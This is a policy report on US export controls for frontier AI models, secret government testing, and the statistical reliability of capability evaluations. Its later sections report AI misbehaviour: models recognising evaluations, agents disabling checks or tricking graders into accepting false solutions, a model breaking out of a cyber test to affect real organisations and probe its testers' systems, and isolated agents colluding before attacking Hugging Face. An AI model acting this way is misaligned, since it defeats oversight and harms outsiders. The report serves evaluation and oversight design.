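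Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers model weights the most straightforward fit for export controls. BIS had listed them in entry 4E091 but was not enforcing it. However, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would have affected mainly foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

The model's answers might instead be the controlled technology, if they contain what someone needs to carry out a cyberattack. This reading fits the definition better, but it covers only the dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which the two sides dispute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter named the models but never mentioned their answers.

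### Whether using a model is an export

The second legal question is whether an American company exports anything when its AI model answers a question from a person in Canada. In advisory opinions on cloud software from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that letting customers use software on a remote computer is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years.

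The regulations also require a "release" for a deemed export inside the United States. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review notes that a Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the code.

The government's best reply is that a rival can copy part of Fable's ability without seeing its weights, by training its own model on enough of Fable's answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of it. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can laboriously work out the source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

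That answer is more convincing about the wording of the regulations than about the danger. Distilling a model can take much less computing power than training one from scratch, so access to a model may give away more than access to ordinary software does. But this is a reason to change the rules, which BIS had not done before it sent the letter.

The government's position also creates a difficulty, because the regulations exempt software that its owner has distributed widely. If letting people use Fable counts as releasing it, Anthropic could argue that it had already released the model to the public and that the exemption applies.

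The letter's worldwide scope is the hardest part to defend. The military intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Officials could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, but then the list of countries would mean little for any online service. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government's fears a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

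### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

Legion, an American legal software company, sued on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion said it had instantly lost the tool central to its work and could not make up the lost time in such a competitive field. It asked the court to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

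The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the order that Legion wanted the court to block. Judges often dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, but they may let it continue if the government could easily impose a similar order again. The court does not appear to have ruled on the legal questions.

Congress could settle the question of access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items as it regulates exports. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, and that senators from both parties sponsored a Senate version. Mayer Brown described the bill as pending at the end of June, and it does not appear to have become law since.

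Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. It is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has. BIS's November rule on rented computing may be stronger evidence, because it controls the shipment of chips to data centres, so BIS does not have to call the rental itself an export.

### A framework that only companies can read

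The White House met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The executive order classifies the threshold and the tests but not the framework, so many people outside the government expected to read the framework.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would receive the framework's details. An official said that the government did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

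The secrecy affects companies unequally. If a developer asks about five successive models and the government tells it that only the last two are covered, the developer learns roughly where the threshold lies. A start-up that has never taken part has no such answers to work from. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefings would have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

The NSA has taken a leading role in the testing. In late August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

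A separate, more public arrangement followed on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits and protection against models entering computer systems unexpectedly. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

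CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the first deadlines, which the White House announced on 3 December. The companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. No deadline is tied to a test result that would stop a release.

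### CAISI's smaller public role

Before the executive order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, was the government's main tester of AI models. On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The order gave the decision on covered models to the NSA and mentioned the standards agency only as one of those to be consulted.

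Soon after the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July, so the pause had either ended by then or did not cover Chinese models.

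By October CAISI had apparently been renamed CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the center wrote with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They cover what a developer should do when an AI agent escapes its controls during training or testing, such as confirming that the agent is contained before work resumes.

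### Whether rivals already have the capability

Export officials have long considered foreign availability, meaning whether buyers abroad can get an equivalent product elsewhere. If they can, American companies lose sales under a control that does very little to keep the product from a rival. The section of the 2018 act that the June letter cited requires officials to consider how a technology is developing abroad and how well controls would limit its spread.

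CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are the government's best public evidence on this. According to National Law Review, CAISI found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. In July it judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

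Accounts differ on which American model that was. National Law Review names Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Tabbit, a less reliable source, says GLM-5.2 was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. Tabbit's account fits the dates better, since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

CAISI (2026) draws on its own tests and on results that Z.ai reported. It compares models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026). If the stronger model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points behind has odds of 1 to 10 and solves it about 9% of the time.

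If Chinese developers stay six to eight months behind, a model as capable as Fable was in June could be free to download between December 2026 and February 2027. A control on Fable would therefore delay access to that level of capability by a few months at most. The delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair software, so foreign availability is a better argument for giving trusted partners a short head start than for an indefinite ban.

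This estimate concerns general ability, while the June letter concerned cyberattacks. Private tests of GLM-5.2's cyber skills had mixed results. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports a test of how well models find one common type of access-control fault. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool at 37% and 28%, but behind a purpose-built system at 53% to 61%. In another test, it solved 28 of 59 challenges.

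Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model had strong technical skills and did best on short, well-defined tasks. These results show that useful hacking ability is already available in a Chinese model, but not that anyone outside the United States has an equivalent of Mythos.

NIST found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but people who run it on their own computers can bypass its safeguards entirely. An attacker who cannot use Fable may therefore turn to a weaker model with no effective restrictions.

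Export controls also affect which models legitimate customers choose. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer if the US government could cut off access to their models overnight. A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. The model beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard.

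### The case for secrecy and discretion

The government has good reasons to keep some of its testing secret. A test of hacking ability may contain working attacks or unpatched software flaws. Publishing the questions would also let developers train on them, either to score well or to stay under the threshold. Chip makers designed the A800 and the H20 to stay within published limits, and developers could similarly design a model around a published score.

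Discretion lets the government act quickly. If Sacks was right about Fable, every day of public consultation would have given attackers another day with the model. BIS took eighteen months to repeal its unused rule on model weights, so its ordinary procedures are too slow for an emergency of this kind. A fixed technical limit may also become obsolete within months, as the history of computer exports shows.

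Some critics accept part of this. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. De Mooy (2026) agrees in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that security review before release is reasonable.

But these arguments mainly support keeping test questions secret and having the power to act quickly. An attacker learns little from the length of a review or the rules for choosing trusted partners. De Mooy points out that for decades the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption but kept its methods of assessing encryption classified. It could similarly publish the type of ability that makes a model covered without revealing the test.

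Publishing a standard would also help the government. If officials had announced one before June, they could have shown that they were applying it to Anthropic for the same reasons they would apply it to anyone else.

### Proposals for a better procedure

De Mooy wants the government to publish which categories of capability make a model covered and what standard of evidence it uses, so that a developer can predict the outcome before training ends. In the invented case from the first section, a model that breaks into 50 of 100 programs needs a licence. The government could publish that it tests for breaking into programs without human help, but keep the programs secret.

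De Mooy also proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. The developer would receive a written explanation, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different authority.

Release by default would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would also let an untested model through if the testers were short of staff. A company might also benefit from giving the testers slow or incomplete access, so the period should start only once they have everything they need.

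The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses mainly on who does the testing. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as separate assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

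These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. However, they rely on government sponsors, often the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking. The Federation also wants the government's standards agency to publish criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy says that about 100 organisations had early access in August and that nobody outside knew why officials had chosen them.

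Mayer Brown's proposal keeps the matter within export control. BIS could publish an entry in 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the regular control list, with technical parameters for the models that need a licence. All developers would face the same rule. BIS used this category in January 2020 for certain software that uses neural networks to analyse satellite images. However, a published entry would not settle whether using a model online is an export, so BIS would probably also need the Remote Access Security Act.

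### Bills in Congress

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. According to De Mooy, the requirements would apply once training reaches 10^26 operations. De Mooy warns that further training that uses little compute can change what a model can do without taking it over such a threshold. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. The bill could therefore miss some of the most capable models.

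The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees about reports of serious incidents, but it would not determine which models are too dangerous to release.

In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to calls for the government to be able to shut down rogue AI. The Center for American Progress mentions it and another recent bill, the Frontier Act, as early attempts at the rules it wants. Those rules would let the executive temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a veto by Congress.

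Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal days before the June letter, in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes. Amodei said the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

A workable law could combine these ideas by letting officials suspend a model at once for up to 30 days if they believed it had a capability from a published list, and requiring a judge's approval to extend the suspension. If Congress had passed such a law before June, Anthropic might still have had to take its models offline on the evening of 12 June. But officials would have had to name the capability, and to keep the models offline after 30 days, they would have had to produce their evidence about Fable in court.

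## How reliable a test result is at a threshold

Governments that restrict a model and companies that declare their own products safe rely on test scores that could easily have been different. The model might have scored higher on other questions or with better prompts from another team. It might also have behaved differently if it had not detected that it was being tested. Chance variation in the score is the easiest of these effects to calculate.

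### Sampling error

The 198 science questions in GPQA-diamond are a sample of all the questions its authors could have asked. A model that can answer half of all such questions will usually score a little above or below 50% on any particular 198. If p is the model's true score and n the number of questions, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true score of 50% on 198 questions, the margin of error is 7 percentage points, so about 95 in 100 such tests would give a score between 43% and 57%. If a regulator used only 50 questions to save money, the margin would be 14 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,400 questions, because halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

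Better statistics can help a little. NIST analyzed the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-diamond, using statistical models that estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the AI. In many cases, this measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. But no method can make 198 questions as informative as 2,400.

*AusClinBench* (2026) tests whether language models follow current Australian clinical policy. The best model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with a 95% interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The pass mark was 95%, raised from 90%. Both marks lie inside the interval, so the verdict was "undecided" under either. It would take about 350 questions to show that a model scoring 92.7% was below the 95% mark. The verdict also depends on the answer key, and would change to a fail if just two of the 127 answers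 marked correct were in fact wrong.

The invented companies from the section on high-risk systems have the same problem. The CV screener placed 372 of 400 shortlisted applicants (93%) in the top third of its ranking. The interval around that result is about 90% to 95%, so the software only just clears its 90% minimum. The gap between men and women was four points, against a maximum of five. If half of the 2,000 applicants were women, the margin of error on the gap is about four points, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about eight points.

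Showing that an error is rare requires a very large test. The stadium camera is allowed at most one false alarm per 10,000 visitors. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, the company would have to test about 30,000 visitors without a single false alarm. A test on 2,000 faces with no false alarms would show only that the rate is probably below one in 670.

### Missed models and wrongly caught ones

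A regulator can respond to sampling error by changing the score at which it acts, but this reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. In the first section's invented case, a model needs an export licence if it breaks into 50 or more of 100 programs. If the law is meant to cover models that can break into at least half of all such programs, a model with a true rate of 55% should need a licence and one with a true rate of 45% should not. The table compares these two models.

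| Officials act at | Chance of missing the 55% model | Chance of catching the 45% model |
|---|---|---|
| 42 of 100 | Under 1% | 76% |
| 50 of 100 | 13% | 18% |
| 58 of 100 | 69% | Under 1% |
| 500 of 1,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Acting at 42 makes sense if a model the test misses could help someone shut down a power grid, while wrongly catching a model only costs its developer a few weeks' sales. If the danger is minor, acting at 50 or even 58 may be better. Only a larger test reduces both kinds of mistake, and even a test with 1,000 programs would not reliably distinguish a model at 49% from one at 51%.

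Tests of the most dangerous abilities tend to be small because each attempt is expensive. The company described in the section on the Code of Practice set its cyber tier at 10 network takeovers in 20 attempts and decided to act at 6. Its model succeeded 7 times, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 18% to 57%. The model may therefore already have reached the tier, and the company was right to leave a margin. Its safeguards failed once in 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 24%.

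A sensible rule would allow three results: above the threshold, below it, or undecided. An undecided result would lead to more testing, and the law would specify how to treat the model in the meantime. *AusClinBench* uses such a rule, but its version has two flaws. The pass mark went up after some results were known, and there is no maximum number of questions. Testers who keep adding questions and checking the result will get a clear verdict by chance more often than the stated 5%.

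### The same model in different hands

Error bars of this kind cover only the luck of the draw. They leave out differences between testers, which can be larger.

In October and November 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same benchmarks on the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, initially differed by more than five points. Yet all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. After sharing code and reading one another's logs, the teams traced the difference to how their software extracted the final answer and how long an answer they allowed. Singapore's score then rose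 from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in America's. The American team had the model reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its prompt. Britain reported a margin of 0.4 points and the United States 0.3, although their scores were more than nine points apart. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the British one, and each institute would have been confident of its result.

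The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. The EU's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and an Australian team ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The teams gave two open models, labelled E and F, the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench and the 79 in Intercode. Each model had ten attempts at each task, the same tools and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. The teams then changed one setting at a time and held the others constant.

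Most of the changes to the test set-up made little difference. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report no significant effect from new prompts or from removing a single tool. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's performance but not Model F's. AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, reports the reverse, with a drop for Model F but not Model E. The small effects overall are encouraging for repeatability between teams that agree on a set-up in advance, though the exercise covered only two fairly weak models.

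The models' inconsistency was a larger problem. Model F had mixed results on 57% of the Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and Model E had mixed results on 49%. A score based on one attempt per task is therefore noisier than one based on ten. If one success is enough to count a task as solved, ten attempts will also produce a much higher score than one. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be enough to estimate an average score.

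According to AISI, faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models could still have solved many of the affected tasks another way, but such faults lower a model's score and make it look less dangerous than it is.

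Grading adds another source of error when a task has no result that can be checked objectively, such as a captured flag or a correct sum. Another part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and compared two AI graders with human ones. The AI graders disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. A regulator could not rely on such graders alone to decide whether a system passes.

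### How much elicitation changes a score

In the 2025 exercise, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Model E often used up its budget, but in more than half of its runs it got stuck repeating nearly the same reasoning. Newer models use the extra tokens much better.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It tested them on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results from two sets of cyber tests. Each model attempted each task five times. The budgets were ten to a thousand times larger than usual, and the models could submit an answer, continue reasoning and submit another. They received feedback on whether each answer was right in one version of the experiment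 but not in the other.

Scores on several of the benchmarks kept rising as token budgets were raised far above the usual level, and newer models usually gained more. Extra tokens helped little on medical questions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that they help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. An attacker can likewise see whether a break-in has worked, so telling the model during a test when it has succeeded is fairly realistic for cyberattacks, though less so for other dangers.

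AISI's clearest measurement comes from its own cyber tasks. It estimated the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the best models, raising only the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about two hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. In a separate test on a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours to take over, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

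A law that said "able to complete a ten-hour hacking task" would thus apply or not apply to the same model depending on how much the tester spent on computing. The law could fix a budget, but the right budget depends on the attacker, since a hostile state can spend far more than a teenager. As AISI points out, computing also gets cheaper, so an ability too expensive for most criminals when a model is released may be one they are able to afford a year later, even if the model hasn't changed.

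AISI is working on a better rule. Testers would raise the token budget until the model stops solving harder tasks, and if the score is still rising when testing ends, they would treat it as a minimum. A developer could then not claim that its model is below a threshold merely because the test ended early. The main objection is cost, since the hardest tasks may need hundreds of millions of tokens per attempt. AISI hopes to predict these results from cheaper runs but has not yet shown that it can.

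### Whether the score measures the danger

A repeatable test may still measure the wrong thing. One cause is contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers in training. Its score then partly reflects memory, and testers will overestimate how well it handles new problems. A provider has little reason to look for contamination when it needs a high score, but good reason to report it when it wants to stay below a capability threshold.

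Agents can also look up the answers during the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the same international network under its new name, NAAIMES, mentions agents that search for answers online, find solution files left in the test environment or disable the checks that would have failed them. AISI built an automated monitor to count such attempts in its own tests, but warns that the monitor may have missed some.

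Saturation has the opposite effect and hides differences at the top. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of even its longest narrow cyber tasks, so it could tell that the models were above a certain level but not how far above. This is not a problem for a fixed threshold well below that level, but it matters for a threshold that moves with the best models and for a company that has to know how close it is to the next risk tier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the same difficulty in November for the abilities that would let AI speed up AI research.

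The hardest thing to establish is whether a score predicts harm. In a 2025 review of about 100 studies of benchmarking problems, Eriksson and colleagues criticised tests that examine a model once and in isolation, because the effects of AI depend on how people and other systems use it. Growing a virus, for example, takes equipment, manual skill and patience as well as the knowledge that exam questions test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI systems are becoming competitive with human experts. Someone who gets expert advice still has to do the laboratory work, however. The Joint Research Centre commissioned a study of what safety benchmarks can contribute to assessing systemic risks.

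Uplift studies measure the danger more directly because they test people using the model. Anthropic ran one for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams of experts worked on a task involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

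These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, so they are weaker evidence than they look. A controlled trial would have a second group attempt the task without the model, but such trials are expensive. If 20% of people can do a task unaided and 40% can do it with a model, researchers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They must also use a harmless substitute for the real weapon, and the developer may have released a better model by the time the trial ends.

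The exercise also had no clear cutoff. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biology threshold, and thezvi agreed, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. Without such a number, the company has to rely on its own judgment, even if the result is measured perfectly.

### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that leading models often notice signs that a situation is artificial. These tests are supposed to show what a model does when it could misbehave, such as whether it sabotages a task or hides what it has done. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it acts as intended, in 96% of cases.

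In 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars were found to contain software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution only then, so the cars passed while polluting heavily on the road. Engineers had programmed this deliberately, but a language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests.

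The 96% figure does not show that this has happened, because a model may suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. But testers have hardly any cases in which the model took the situation for real, so a pass does not provide the evidence it normally would, although a failure is still informative.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Investigators looked at the model's internal workings during automated audits, and an AI grader judged whether awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the grader found this in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A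 regulator would need that estimate, because the audit would still be useful if awareness made the model slightly more careful, but would be worth very little if it turned serious failures into passes.

More realistic tests would help, but perhaps only for a while. Testers also cannot rely on asking the model whether it recognises a test. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure this.

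### Keeping a test contained

Realism also makes tests more dangerous. In one cyber test with internet access left on, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default during its cyber tests. In another case, a faulty set-up had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

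The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also began in a cyber test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on a shared message board. Some of the test problems were impossible, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), and the agents tried to trick the automated grader into accepting false solutions.

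A leak like this harms outsiders and also makes the test result unreliable. The earlier margin of error assumes independent attempts. If agents share hints, a thousand attempts may contain little more information than one, and the score reflects the performance of a group that knows how the grader works.

Testers can cut off the internet, but some tasks then become impossible. In the 2025 exercise, failed internet connections occurred in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks. A convincing copy of the internet inside the test would keep the model contained and those tasks possible, but it would be expensive to build. Until testers can do that, an official who demands the strongest elicitation, with safeguards off and a large budget, is also asking for the most dangerous version of the test, so the containment needs to be checked before the model's score.

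### Written guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, has begun to write down good practice. Its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment until March 2026, and the network's July guidance builds on it. Testers should decide what they are measuring before they start, report the uncertainty, keep full logs and read the transcripts of failed runs. They should also improve their prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another, because prompts adjusted to particular questions will inflate the model's score on them.

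There is good evidence for keeping and sharing logs, which is how the three institutes found the error behind Singapore's low score in 2024. Separating the questions is also sound, but it increases sampling error because fewer questions count toward the final score. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for that score. For GPQA-diamond, that leaves 40 to 59 questions, with a margin of error of 13 to 15 points at a true score of 50%.

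The network's guidance is voluntary and mainly covers tests with automatic grading. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, uplift studies and most of the problems specific to agents, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names as a subject for future guidance. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so an official who follows its advice on testing and gets a score of 52% against a threshold of 50% will find no guidance on what to do with that score.

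### Hidden questions

The standard way to deal with contamination is to keep the test questions secret. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

If test questions are secret, outsiders cannot find mistakes in them. *AusClinBench* needed corrections to its answers after publication, and two wrong answers could have decided the verdict. An independent reviewer could check a secret test in confidence, and the agency could publish old questions once it had replaced them. But *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of how people check benchmarks, acknowledges that a benchmark can pass every check the study proposes and still not measure what it should. Secrecy also does not address weak elicitation or models that recognise a test.

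### Accredited testers

An accreditation scheme would let only approved organisations run tests with legal consequences. This would exclude amateurs, but formal qualifications are not enough to ensure consistent results. In the 2024 exercise, three national institutes with expert staff got results on school mathematics that differed by more than five points.

Laboratories that test physical products often have to show that they get the right result on a sample that other laboratories have also measured. An accrediting body could check AI testers in the same way. It would give every applicant the same model and tasks, compare the scores, and refuse any that could not explain a large difference. The network's joint exercises are a working prototype, although they take months and participants need access to one another's logs.

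Testers could still agree on a wrong result if they all used the same benchmark with faulty answers or all set the token budget too low. An accrediting body could catch the budget mistake by secretly including, among the models to be tested, one whose abilities at high budgets it already knew.

### Testing again after changes

A test result applies to the version tested. In spring 2026, about a month after Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A certificate based on tests of the earlier version would already have been misleading.

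Testing every small update in full would be wasteful, so regulators need a way to tell which changes matter. A 2025 Joint Research Centre study proposes using changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one. But showing that behaviour has stayed the same takes a large test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) looked at models that developers had shrunk to make them cheaper to run. To certify that a compressed model was within two points of the original, a tester would typically need 749 GPQA-type questions and 2,164 from MMLU, a broader test of knowledge. By the same arithmetic, the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond could rule out only changes of about four points or more.

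Repeated tests also give a company more chances to score below 50 by luck. The model with a true rate of 55% has a 13% chance of scoring below 50 in one test of 100 programs. If its developer makes trivial changes and takes five tests with fresh programs, the chance of at least one score below 50 is about 51%. A law that lets the latest result replace the earlier ones would reward repeated testing. Officials should therefore require the developer to register each test before it starts and, unless the model has really changed, add the results together.
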